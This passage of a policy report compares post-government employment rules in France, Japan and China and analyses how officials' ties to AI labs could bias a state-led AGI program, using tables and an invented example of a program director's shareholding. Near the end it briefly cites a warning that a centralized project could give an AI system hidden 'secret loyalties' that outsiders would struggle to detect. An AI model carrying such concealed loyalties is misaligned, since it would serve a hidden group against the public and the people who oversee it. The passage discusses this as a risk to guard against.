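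Under French rules, an official in Anna Cole's position could not join Lab A for three years, compared with one year under the American Procurement Integrity Act. The French ban would also cover working for Lab A's parent company or advising the lab without pay.

France's High Authority for the Transparency of Public Life, an independent body, reviews the moves of former ministers and senior civil servants. It can approve a job, approve it with restrictions or reject it as incompatible with the person's former post, and its rulings are binding. In 2022 it blocked Cédric O, who had been minister for digital affairs until that May, from joining the board of Atos, which supplied supercomputers to the French nuclear weapons program. It let him open a consultancy on condition that he not lobby his former colleagues. The following year he became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, France's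 leading AI lab, and argued publicly against strict European rules for general-purpose models. He could not have supervised Mistral as minister because it did not exist then.

Officers go through a separate military ethics commission, which advises the defense minister.

Prosecutors have found the criminal ban hard to use. François Pérol advised President Nicolas Sarkozy on the economy while two French banking groups were arranging a merger, and in 2009 he left to run the merged bank. Courts acquitted him in 2015 and again on appeal in 2017. The main issue was whether he had carried out one of the functions listed in the law or had only kept the president informed. Emil Michael's role in the Anthropic dispute is hard to determine for the same reason.

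### Amakudari in Japan

Japanese ministries have traditionally placed retiring officials in companies and organizations that the ministries oversee or buy from, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Ministries expected officials to leave once their contemporaries had overtaken them, often in their fifties, so personnel offices arranged second careers for them. Companies took the retirees to stay on good terms with the ministry. The study by Asai and colleagues linked such hires to contracts, which suggests that the companies benefited.

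One of the worst cases involved the defense ministry's predecessor. In 2006 prosecutors charged senior officials of the Defense Facilities Administration Agency, which managed construction at military bases, with rigging bids. The officials had shared out contracts partly according to how many of the agency's retirees each company employed. Officials didn't have to negotiate their own post-retirement jobs, because the agency as a whole was looking after its retirees. The government abolished the agency in 2007.

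Japan used to forbid officials from joining closely connected companies without permission for two years after leaving office. A 2007 law, in force from the end of 2008, replaced this ban with rules on conduct. Officials may not arrange jobs for one another or, while still in office, look for work at companies they deal with. For two years after leaving, they may not lobby their old office about contracts or official decisions involving their new employer. The penalty for breaking the lobbying ban is normally a fine of at most ¥100,000 (less than $1,000), unless the former official asked for something improper.

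Since 2015, similar rules have covered the defense ministry's civilians and the armed forces, with a review panel inside the ministry. A large exception is that the ministry may still find jobs for uniformed personnel, most of whom have to retire in their fifties.

The best evidence on compliance comes from outside defense. In 2017 the commission that monitors the civil service rules found that Japan's education ministry had arranged a university post for a retiring bureau chief. The ministry's top official resigned, and an internal inquiry found dozens of violations. Staff had used a retired colleague as a go-between because the ban on arranging jobs applied only to serving officials. The commission caught this ministry eight years after the ban took effect, and it's hard to know how many others it missed.

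### Which rules can stop a move

| | Length | What is banned | Who decides | Penalty | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly one or two years; life of the matter for contracts the official worked on | Mainly contact to influence officials; pay from certain contractors for one year | The statutes, with advice from ethics officers | Prison or fines, but none in section 1045 | 113 federal employees in the government's surveys of prosecutions, 39 from the Pentagon |
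| Britain | Up to two years | Lobbying and work on government bids, plus limits fitted to the job | Independent Adviser, Civil Service Commission or the person's department | Possible repayment of severance for ministers | Published letters about breaches |
| European Defence Agency | Two years | Any job the agency forbids, or work outside its conditions | The agency | Disciplinary action | Ombudsman's criticism of the Airbus approval |
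| France | Three years | Working for, advising or investing in a company the official dealt with | Transparency authority; defense minister for officers; courts | Up to three years in prison and a €200,000 fine | Atos job blocked; Pérol acquitted |
| Japan | Two years for lobbying | Arranged jobs, job-seeking at connected companies, lobbying the old office | Monitoring commission; a defense ministry panel for its own staff | Discipline and small fines; prison for improper requests | Education ministry case of 2017 |

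France has the strongest power to stop someone from taking a job, backed by both a binding ruling and a criminal law. The European Defence Agency can also forbid a job, but did not do so in an important case. The United States can forbid one only in narrow cases, such as a program manager joining her own supplier within a year. British reviewers can recommend a delay or call a job unsuitable, and a former minister who ignores them risks bad publicity and perhaps losing £17,000. Japan dropped its general ban and now mostly regulates how officials find jobs and whom they contact afterward.

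Nobody has compared what officials bought under the five systems, so none of this shows that France has less favoritism than Britain or Japan. The French ban also has a drawback that a lobbying ban avoids, because it keeps people who know a company's products from working at that company, where they could be most useful.

Who decides an officer's case may matter more than how long the ban lasts. In Britain, France and Japan, the defense ministry or its minister decides cases involving military personnel, and Japan's ministry also tries to find jobs for many of them.

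## How China moves people between state, army and technology firms

In China, the Communist Party orders many of the moves that other countries only allow or forbid. Officials who move between a ministry and a state-owned arms maker usually do so because the Party has sent them. A company has less to offer them, since their next post depends on the Party. But the Party can also use its control over appointments to place people where they will carry out its wishes.

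### How the Party assigns careers

China's *Civil Servant Law* (2018) includes the principle that the Party manages "cadres", meaning officials and managers in public posts. Civil servants can exchange posts with people doing public work in state-owned companies, and agencies can bring in leaders from those companies, universities and research institutes. Senior officials rotate between regions and departments under a plan. Civil servants may request a transfer, but they must accept one if ordered. The exchange system does not include private companies, so an official must resign or retire to pursue a career in one.

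The Party also chooses who runs the biggest state companies. Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard's *Politics and Business Group Formation in China* (2012) explains that the Party's Organization Department, which handles personnel, controls the top posts at about fifty of them. These companies include the main weapons and aerospace groups, whose heads rank with vice ministers.

Agencies can also lend officials through temporary postings, called *guazhi*. The official works on a major project or special task but stays on the home agency's staff. The city of Hangzhou did something similar with private businesses in 2019, assigning officials to 100 companies, including Alibaba, according to Reuters. Such an official can help a company get permits and also tell the city what the company is doing.

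Suppose a ministry official is choosing an AI model and one bidder is a large state-owned telecom company. The Party fills the company's leadership posts, so the company can't promise her one. She therefore has less reason than Anna Cole, the imaginary American general, to trade a favor for a job. But if her superiors prefer that bidder, she has a strong reason to agree, because they influence her next posting.

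### Three engineers who became politicians

Zhang Guoqing, Yuan Jiajun and Ma Xingrui all ran parts of the arms or space industry before the Party moved them into politics. Zhang came from Norinco, which makes weapons, and the other two from the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), which builds rockets, spacecraft and missiles. In the table, a Party secretary is the top official of a province or city, above the governor or mayor.

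| | Senior company post | Main political posts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Guoqing | General manager of Norinco | Mayor of Chongqing and Tianjin, Party secretary of Liaoning | Vice premier, Politburo member, named Party secretary of Shanghai |
| Yuan Jiajun | Deputy general manager of CASC | Governor and Party secretary of Zhejiang | Party secretary of Chongqing, Politburo member |
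| Ma Xingrui | General manager of CASC | Party secretary of Shenzhen, governor of Guangdong, Party secretary of Xinjiang | Expelled from the Party and charged with bribery |

Yuan was 33 when he became a deputy commander of the Shenzhou-1 spacecraft project in 1995, according to China-US Focus. He entered politics in early 2012 with a leadership post in Ningxia, a poor northwestern region. He was still running Chongqing on November 30, 2026, when Phoenix's *Yuan Jiajun Inspects Party Discipline Work in Liangjiang New Area* (2026) reported that he had watched a demonstration of software that monitors bids on public projects. Zhang was appointed in Shanghai a week later. CNA's *China's Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing will serve as Shanghai party chief* (2026) reports that he replaces Chen Jining, whom the authorities have placed under investigation.

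Few Chinese politicians have defense-industry backgrounds, but those who do rose quickly. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Jinping Has Further Boosted the Military-Industrial Group of China* counts 17 on the Central Committee, the Party's leadership body of about 200, elected in 2017, and 15 on the one elected in 2022. None of the 17 sat on the Politburo, the committee's inner circle, but four of the 15 did. Asia Society's *Rise of China's Military-Industrial Leaders Will Heat Up Race Against U.S* counts five among the 13 new Politburo members of 2022 because it includes people who trained as military engineers.

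Ma's path looks the most like an American conflict of interest. In 2013 he went from running CASC to running the government agency that oversees the defense industry, including CASC. China's Civil Servant Law requires officials to recuse themselves when their own interests, a close relative's interests or anything else could affect their fairness. But it doesn't set a fixed period for recusal from matters involving a former employer, unlike the Pentagon rule that Michael Obadal is subject to over Anduril.

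These careers don't show that the arms industry captured the state. Zhang Qingwei was once Ma and Yuan's superior at CASC, but Asia Society notes that he fell behind them in politics, so seniority at the company did not determine who rose. Wu (2024), in *Xi Jinping's Self-Defeating Governance*, links the promotion of these technocrats to a turn toward a more militarized economy and homegrown technology. They may have brought that outlook with them, or Xi may have promoted them because they already agreed with him. His control over appointments makes the second explanation more likely. A better test would compare how arms companies were treated in provinces run by former arms executives and in similar provinces run by others.

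### The purges

Officials sold favors despite the Party's control over careers. According to Xinhua's *Ma Xingrui expelled from CPC, public office* (2026), investigators found that Ma had taken bribes in exchange for help with business, project contracts and promotions. When the Party hands out the best jobs, officials who influence its choices can sell promotions.

Ma lost his seat in the national legislature in June 2026, and in July the authorities announced his expulsion from the Party. On November 5, state media reported that prosecutors had charged him in Yichang, in central China. Xinhua's *Prosecutors Indict Ma Xingrui on Suspicion of Bribery* (2026) lists the posts he allegedly used to take bribes, from his management jobs at CASC to the political posts the Party later gave him. Caixin's *Typical Cases of New-Type Duty Crimes* (2026) links to a report that the alleged bribery may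 have lasted 25 years. The indictment announcement doesn't identify who paid him or for which contracts, and it mentions no verdict.

The military purge has reached both buyers and sellers of weapons. Li Shangfu ran the department that buys the armed forces' equipment before he became defense minister in March 2023. He lost the post that October, and the Party expelled him in June 2024. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Purges* (2025), the official findings included that he violated political discipline and resisted investigation. Official statements also accused him of taking and paying bribes. Zhang Youxia, who ran weapons buying before Li, became the army's top general. The authorities announced an investigation of him in January 2026, and the Central Committee confirmed his expulsion in October, along with those of Ma Xingrui and about thirty others, according to AP's *Former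 Chinese Politburo member Ma Xingrui charged with taking bribes* (2026).

Three senior executives of the defense contractors CASC, Norinco and the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a missile maker, lost their seats in the national advisory body in December 2023. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #2* (2025) reports that investigators had pursued several senior people at those companies and at China South Industries Group, which makes guns and munitions. One of them, a manager named Liu, had moved to China South from the car industry in 2018. Newcomers have fewer connections in the arms business, but that evidently didn't protect him from investigation.

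It is hard to tell how much of this was about corruption. Analysts told AP that the campaign also enforces loyalty to Xi, and a general who had lost Xi's trust could face a bribery charge that others escape. Saxena's *No One Left Behind* describes a usual sequence in which an officer loses his seat in the legislature, then his Party membership, and finally faces military prosecutors. Outsiders see these steps but rarely the evidence. The number of officers purged therefore reflects the leadership's choices about whom to pursue, and can't be used to estimate how many weapons contracts involved a bribe. Still, the authorities have accused people on both sides of the same purchases, as we would expect if contracts were being bought and sold.

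### Limits on leaving

Like the French ban, Chinese law restricts taking the job itself. For three years after they resign or retire, agency leaders and officials who held leadership posts at county level or above can't work for a business directly related to their former duties. For other civil servants, the ban lasts two years. Both bans also cover other profit-making activities in the same field, so an official can't avoid them by becoming a consultant.

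Former officials who break the ban first get an order to stop by a deadline. If they ignore it, the market regulator confiscates their earnings, orders the company to dismiss them and fines the company one to five times that amount. But the law doesn't define "directly related", so an official who wrote general AI policy might argue that this work wasn't directly related to any one lab.

Civil servants can't resign while they hold posts involving state secrets, or after leaving such a post until a required waiting period ends. They also can't resign while they are under investigation or have important unfinished work. Many officials who choose AI systems for security agencies are presumably covered by the secrecy rule.

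A 2017 guideline requires departing officials to report their career plans (Sixth Tone, *Chinese Officials to Face Career Restrictions After They Resign*, 2017). The Party's discipline commission then began a campaign against "escape-style resignations". It listed the phrase among its top ten anti-corruption buzzwords of 2022 (RFA, *China to pursue officials who flee through 'revolving door'*). A commentary by Liang (2025) describes the main patterns: some officials favor a company and collect a large adviser's fee from it after resigning, while others resign because they expect an investigation, or keep interfering in their old field after they leave. In October 2026 the Central Committee called for more action against such resignations and for tighter rules on side jobs, temporary postings and later employment.

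### A bank executive who waited to be thanked

*Bank Vice President Becomes Company's Vice Chairman After Leaving* (Liu, 2026) describes a deferred reward in a case that China's top court and top prosecutor published in November 2026. In August 2018, a vice president of a state-controlled bank, whom the court identified only as Zhang, helped a company get a 150 million yuan loan. The chairman of an investment firm with a stake in that company offered to thank him in person. Zhang replied that he was about to leave the bank and that the thanks should wait until then. The chairman promised him a post on the firm's board.

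Three months later Zhang became the board's vice chairman. By March 2021 he had received 3.89 million yuan and attended one board meeting. His wife earned 400,000 yuan as a director of a fund company whose parent he had helped, though she never visited its office. Together they received 4.29 million yuan. The same amount appears in a Caixin headline about Zhang Huayu, a former vice president of China Everbright Bank, so he is almost certainly the man in the case. In 2023 a court in Shandong province sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison for these and other bribes.

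The court counted all of the couple's pay as bribes because they had done no real work for it. In another case from the same set, the court subtracted a reasonable salary from the bribe total because the official's associate had worked. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Typical Cases of New and Hidden Duty Crimes* (2026) describes a third case, which resembles what Boeing did for Darleen Druyun's relatives. A builder set up a steel-trading company for the daughter of an official who had helped it win work, and supplied the premises, capital and staff. The court treated the company's profit of 11.55 million yuan as a bribe to her father.

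The bank case depended on a promise made before Zhang left. A prosecutor told Liu that such a promise is the hardest part to prove, because it may be a sentence at dinner or a message about looking after someone later. Investigators infer it from testimony and the order of events. Some promises are also written down. Banyuetan's *Don't Let the "Lingering Warmth of Power" Breed Corruption* (2026), an article in a state magazine, describes a hospital director who gave a friend an equipment contract worth nearly 100 million yuan before retiring. The friend promised him 26.6 million yuan afterward and wrote him an IOU.

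An official who only hopes for a reward would leave no such evidence in China either. The three-year ban might delay the reward, but Banyuetan also describes a former head of a provincial land department who still influenced approvals and appointments through old subordinates more than ten years after retiring. Because the authorities chose which cases to publicize, these cases can't show how often officials obey the rules.

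### How the Party reaches private technology companies

Private companies choose their own managers, so the Party has to influence them in other ways. Its constitution calls for a Party organization in any workplace with at least three Party members, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state company, the Party committee discusses and decides major matters. In a private one, it has a weaker formal role, which is to promote Party policy and see that the company obeys the law. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the telecom company Huawei, has said that its committee deals with employees' conduct and stays out of business decisions. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies don't publish the committees' minutes.

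The state can also buy a seat on the board. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1 percent stake in a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models. The investor named an official, Wu Shugang, as one of the subsidiary's three directors, which is more influence than a 1 percent stake would normally bring.

Some executives receive seats in the national legislature or in the advisory body that meets alongside it. Lei Jun of the phone and car maker Xiaomi and Liu Qingfeng of the speech-recognition company iFlytek became legislators, and Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 joined the advisory body. Pony Ma of Tencent and Robin Li of Baidu lost their seats when new terms began in 2023. Because the Party vets the candidates, a seat is partly a reward for companies it approves of.

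The seat also seems to help the company. In *The Returns to Office in a "Rubber Stamp" Parliament* (2014), Rory Truex compared companies whose chief executives joined the legislature with similar companies. The legislators' companies had annual share returns about 1.5 percentage points higher and operating profit margins 3 to 4 points higher. Truex attributes much of this to the good impression a seat makes on outsiders, so the gain doesn't prove that legislators obtained contracts or favorable laws. But the gain does give executives a reason to keep the Party's approval.

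### The Huawei résumés

Huawei's staff have drawn more scrutiny than any other company's. Ren Zhengfei was an army engineer before he founded it in 1987. In *Huawei Technologies' Links to Chinese State Security Services* (2019), the economist Christopher Balding examined résumés leaked from Chinese recruitment sites and concluded that important mid-level technical staff had strong backgrounds in military or intelligence work. News reports put the number with such links at about 100. One person appeared to hold a post at a military university while working at Huawei, which is more worrying than past service because he would have answered to both.

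Huawei replied that it could not verify the résumés and that it requires recruits from the military or government to prove they have ended those relationships. People write their own résumés and may exaggerate or describe secret work vaguely. The leaked résumés were also not a random sample of Huawei's almost 190,000 employees, so the study can't show how common such backgrounds were. China's armed forces train many communications engineers, and any large telecom company would probably hire some. OpenAI has a former NSA director on its board, and it would also look close to an intelligence agency if judged by résumés alone.

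Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Huawei staff had worked with people from military organizations on at least ten published research projects over about a decade, on subjects including AI and radio communications. Huawei said it was not aware of its employees publishing such research as individuals. The papers show cooperation, but they don't show that the army placed anyone in the company or that Huawei spied for it.

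The Chinese state may not need to place its own people in technology firms, because the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work. An engineer with no military past would have the same duty to help as a former officer, though the officer might be more willing and better understand what intelligence agencies wanted.

### The leading AI companies

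Less is known about the staff of China's AI labs. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 researchers who had written papers for DeepSeek. More than half had studied and worked only in China. The study was about where China gets its talent, and having studied at a Chinese university is not in itself a military tie.

Most of the other evidence concerns contracts and cooperation between organizations. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the AI company Zhipu, alleging that it was helping to modernize China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. That June a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting military and intelligence operations and appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records. Those mentions could reflect sales by DeepSeek,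 but its models are free to download, so another supplier could have used them without its help.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense groups were among the leading suppliers, but many of the winners were newer companies with no reported state ownership. The military can therefore buy AI from private firms without controlling their managers' careers. But the notices leave out secret contracts and don't show whether a former officer helped a company win.

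The state also appears to limit where AI staff can travel. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These restrictions make it harder for foreign labs to recruit AI staff, and give the staff more reason to stay on good terms with the government. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither showed that officials had told DeepSeek what to build.

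## Would these moves bias a state-led AGI program?

The revolving door would work differently depending on the form of a state-led program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

The most centralized form of state-led AGI program would be a single government project like the Manhattan Project. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites that recommendation and argues that the current situation can't continue because China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

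A president might be able to create such a project without nationalizing any company. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a president who used this power to monopolize computing resources could in effect ban frontier training runs outside the government's project. Experts disagree about whether that would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

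The state could also pay existing labs to do the work and supervise them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a project that the United States and eight allies would found. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. It would be modeled on Intelsat, a satellite organization that many countries owned jointly.

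In the loosest form, the labs would go on building what they liked, but the government would control which models they released and to whom. The United States moved toward this in 2026.

If the state hires labs, its officials will choose and supervise them, much as Pentagon buyers do with contractors. If it runs the project itself, it will probably have to recruit most of its engineers from the labs, and many of them will expect to go back.

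### The 2026 pre-release arrangement

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyberattack and defense capabilities. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and they work with the government to choose those partners. None of this may be read as mandatory licensing under the order. The order doesn't define a covered model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

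One of Paul Nakasone's successors at the NSA therefore decides which OpenAI models the arrangement covers, and may later want a seat on OpenAI's board like Nakasone's.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take down its Mythos and Fable models until July 1. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which companies got early access, a choice the labs had previously made. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

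*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law authorizing it. Its author, Adam Conner, made a similar case in the legal journal Lawfare, so the two articles aren't independent. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

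This arrangement is still far from a state-led program to build AGI, because the labs decide what to train and pay for the training. But a few officials already make technical judgments about a few companies, based on classified tests.

### What the officials would decide

Five kinds of decision in a state-led program could make a large difference to a lab:

- **Choice of lab.** Officials would pick the company that trains the main model, or whose engineers run the project.
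- **Safety standards.** A test that one lab's models already pass could cost its rivals months of work.
- **Halting a training run.** Stopping a run because a model behaves dangerously could waste a great deal of money and embarrass the lab in charge.
- **Secrecy.** Classifying test results could protect the country, and also hide a lab's failures.
- **Access.** A company that gets the finished model early can build products on it, or repair its software, before its competitors can.

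Forethought's international project would require a two-thirds majority, and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries, for the biggest decisions. These include what values and rules to build into the AI, when to deploy it, and whether to release its weights, but the choice of contractor isn't listed. If that counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could make it alone, because it would hold 52 percent of the votes. American officials' ties to the labs would then matter almost as much as in a purely American project.

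The argument that job moves would bias such decisions has four premises:

1. Only a few companies can build frontier models.
2. Most people who can judge those companies' work have worked for one of them or may want to.
3. Such ties change some official decisions.
4. Secrecy, and results that are hard to judge, would hide the change.

If all four hold, the program would sometimes favor a lab when a disinterested official would not have, and outsiders would rarely find out.

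### Few companies and few independent experts

The Center for American Progress says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead American developers, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also building frontier models. A shortage of suppliers can leave less room for favoritism, because a government that needs every good lab may hire them all, as the Pentagon did in July 2025 when it gave four labs awards with the same maximum value.

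A government can use several suppliers more easily when it is buying finished models than when it is paying for one enormous training run, but even the cost of that run wouldn't necessarily force it to choose a single lab. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but that two could still pay for themselves if the revenue from AGI were more than double the cost of training it. The number of suppliers would therefore depend partly on how the state designed the program, and officials' ties would have the most influence if it used only one.

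Recent events at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, show how hard it is to find qualified people without ties to AI labs. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the office, but soon dropped him. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the Washington Post reported that this happened after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reports a vaguer explanation from a Commerce official, who said the department had decided to go in another direction.

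His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technology research. So the government could find a senior scientist who hadn't come from a frontier lab. But Fall resigned in July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), too soon to show how well an outsider could judge the labs.

Burns's removal is also a poor example of an ethics rule at work, because the administration seems to have objected to Anthropic more than to lab ties in general. It was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, while its Tech Force was planning to borrow managers from partner companies including OpenAI and xAI.

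If the state keeps insiders out, it may be unable to tell when a lab is wrong. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained that the government hadn't hired the experts it needed and was approving models through an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. An official who can't evaluate a model has to trust the lab's account of it, so banning insiders could give the labs more influence over the program.

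A program could instead hire evaluators from all the labs so that their loyalties cancel out. Suppose four evaluators score bids from Lab A and Lab B out of 100, and each adds four points to their former lab's bid. With two evaluators from each lab, both average scores rise by two points and the ranking stays the same. With three from Lab A and one from Lab B, Lab A's average rises by three points and Lab B's by one. Lab A's two-point advantage is enough to decide a close contest, but the program could avoid it by balancing the panel.

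Balancing people from different labs doesn't help when the labs want the same thing. If the same four people have to decide whether to halt a training run, all of them may have spent years at companies where people normally fixed the problem and continued the run, in which case none of them would offset the others. Balance wouldn't help with a decision to make the program larger either, since every lab would probably welcome that.

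### How well the earlier evidence fits

The table compares the evidence for each route by which a job or a holding could influence a decision.

| Route | Best evidence | Strength of proof | Fit with an AGI program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading a favor for a job | Convictions of Darleen Druyun and Robert Burke | Proved in court, but says nothing about frequency | Good for the choice of lab |
| Hoping for a job | Patent examiners who favored firms that later hired them | Strong statistics, with the motive inferred | Good for model testers, weaker for decisions by large teams |
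| Owning shares | Price rises when companies' people joined the Pentagon; Emil Michael's xAI stake | Shows that officials or companies could gain, not that a decision changed | Very good, because the program could transform a lab's value |
| Using contacts after leaving | More contracts and more price increases after companies hired officials | Moderate, because companies may hire when they expect to sell more | Moderate, because a program might award few contracts |
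| Sharing the industry's outlook | Theory of cultural capture | Weak, with no direct test in defense | Potentially the best, especially for halting a run |

The strongest proof of bias comes from crude bargains over aircraft and training courses. A shared outlook could affect more decisions in an AGI program than a bargain would, but there is much less evidence of that kind of bias.

Political leaders may also overrule the officials. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had received Amazon's complaint about Anthropic's safety, according to Axios. Its article *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the breakdown largely to clashing personalities and poor communication. Nobody needed a past or future job at a rival lab to decide on the controls, and the former officials on Anthropic's staff didn't prevent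 them.

But leaders are more likely to intervene in a public fight than over the pass mark in a classified test, and when they do, they may bring in someone else's interests. In May, Trump rejected an earlier draft of the June order hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Sacks, a venture capitalist, had left his White House post two months earlier to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers. He may have been right about the draft, but a president who listens to investors is an unreliable check on officials with ties to industry.

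### A director with a small stake

In this invented example, Laura Hayes directs a national AGI program on a salary of $200,000. She owns $300,000 of shares in Lab A, worth about as much as Michael Obadal's vested stake in Anduril. Lab A and Lab B are competing for the program's main contract. Investors expect Lab A's value to rise 20 percent if it wins and fall 40 percent if it loses.

if Lab A wins: $300,000 × 20 percent = a gain of $60,000

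if Lab B wins: $300,000 × 40 percent = a loss of $120,000

difference = $180,000

The choice is therefore worth almost eleven months' salary to Hayes, three times the gain from winning alone. If she is only one of several people with a say, and her support makes Lab A 25 percentage points more likely to win, her support is worth a quarter as much on average, or $45,000, which is still nearly three months' pay.

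These percentages may be too low for a program that makes one lab dominant. The xAI shares that Emil Michael sold in January 2026 had risen at least fivefold in ten months, mostly for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon. A similar rise would earn Hayes $1.2 million, or six years' salary.

The conflict-of-interest law already bars Hayes from the decision unless she sells her holdings or gets a waiver. But it may not bar her from a general decision to double the program's budget, even though that could raise the value of every lab.

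Selling the shares would also leave her job prospects unchanged. If Lab A would pay her $600,000 a year after she left government, roughly what Anduril paid Obadal, she would earn $400,000 more than her government salary in the first year, more than twice what the choice of contractor is worth to her as a shareholder. She might still choose honestly, and Lab B might pay her just as much.

### Whether anyone would notice

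The 2026 arrangement is already very secret. The White House finalized its framework for reviewing models in August but didn't publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The companies that had read it were mostly large, and the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The public doesn't know, among other things, which models the framework covers (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

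The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on September 1, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index, which lists a seven-page framework and 28 messages telling labs which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government argued that the partners' names came from the labs' confidential customer lists and that disclosure could gravely damage national security.

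Both reasons may be good, but without the names, outsiders cannot check whether officials with ties to a lab gave that lab's customers earlier access than its rivals' customers.

A secret program can still have checks. Inspectors general and members of Congress can see classified papers, and a company that loses out can go to court, as Anthropic did. Even Protect Democracy's lawsuit produced a dated list of records the public hadn't known about.

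These checks work best when somebody knows about the decision and has a reason to object. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon had blacklisted it, but a lab that fails a classified test may not know that the testers passed a competitor with similar results. If the state merges the labs into one project, no competitor may be left to complain. Forethought's 2024 paper lists this among the dangers of a single project, because fewer people outside it would have both the technical expertise to expose malpractice and a reason to do so.

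The program's decisions would also be hard to judge by their results. The Air Force can usually tell whether a tanker refuels other aircraft, but if an AGI program stops a training run, nobody learns whether the model would have been dangerous. If it continues the run and nothing bad happens, the decision may have been sound or merely lucky. An official could therefore favor a lab in many such decisions without leaving an obvious failure for auditors to investigate.

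Publishing test results would help, but Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that the June order made it uncertain whether the federal testing center could share its findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should have verifiable evidence for such important judgments and shouldn't have to rely on trust in institutions.

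### When the state gains control of the labs

Former security officials inside a lab could also help the state control it. Forethought predicted in a 2024 paper that any AGI project would work closely with the U.S. government, and more closely if there were fewer projects, because a president has limited attention to divide among them. It warned that a single project would make it easier to give an AI system "secret loyalties", meaning a hidden tendency to serve a particular person or group, and that fewer outsiders would have the skills to detect them.

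If the same people moved back and forth between that project and the security agencies, there would be even fewer independent experts. An engineer who hoped to return to the NSA might hesitate to report that the agency had tampered with a model.

The paper tentatively concludes that centralizing AGI development would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it stresses how uncertain this is. The 2026 proposal for an international project raises a similar concern but views centralization more favorably. It argues that a temporary monopoly could give its members time to slow down at dangerous moments, and that each country would have a reason to stop the others from seizing control. The leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centers, which would protect them against an American takeover of the project and prevent a program director with ties to a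 lab from continuing a training run against their wishes.

But the state can control the labs without allies inside them, through export controls, contracts and possibly the Defense Production Act. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. The Center for American Progress imagines a government that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to the best models before an election and denies it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a ban on hiring former officials would not prevent it.

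Movement between government and industry might even make such abuse harder. A program engineer who can get a well-paid job at a lab can more easily refuse an improper order and resign. Chinese officials have less freedom to do so because their next posts depend on the Party. So a rule that stopped American engineers from returning to industry would reduce one source of bias, but it would also make them more dependent on their superiors.

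### What each safeguard would block

| Safeguard | Route it blocks | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling shares before starting | Gains from shares | Job hopes, loyalty, shared outlook | Taxes and poor prices for private shares |
| Four years away from a former employer's business | Loyalty to that company | Favors to the whole industry | The official's knowledge of that lab |
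| Four years without pay from companies the agency deals with | Traded jobs and most job hopes | Jobs in the fifth year, or for relatives | Fewer recruits |
| Four years without lobbying | Use of contacts | Former officials' general advice to companies | Less useful contact with industry |
| Paid cooling-off period | Same as an unpaid ban of equal length | Jobs after it ends | Public money |
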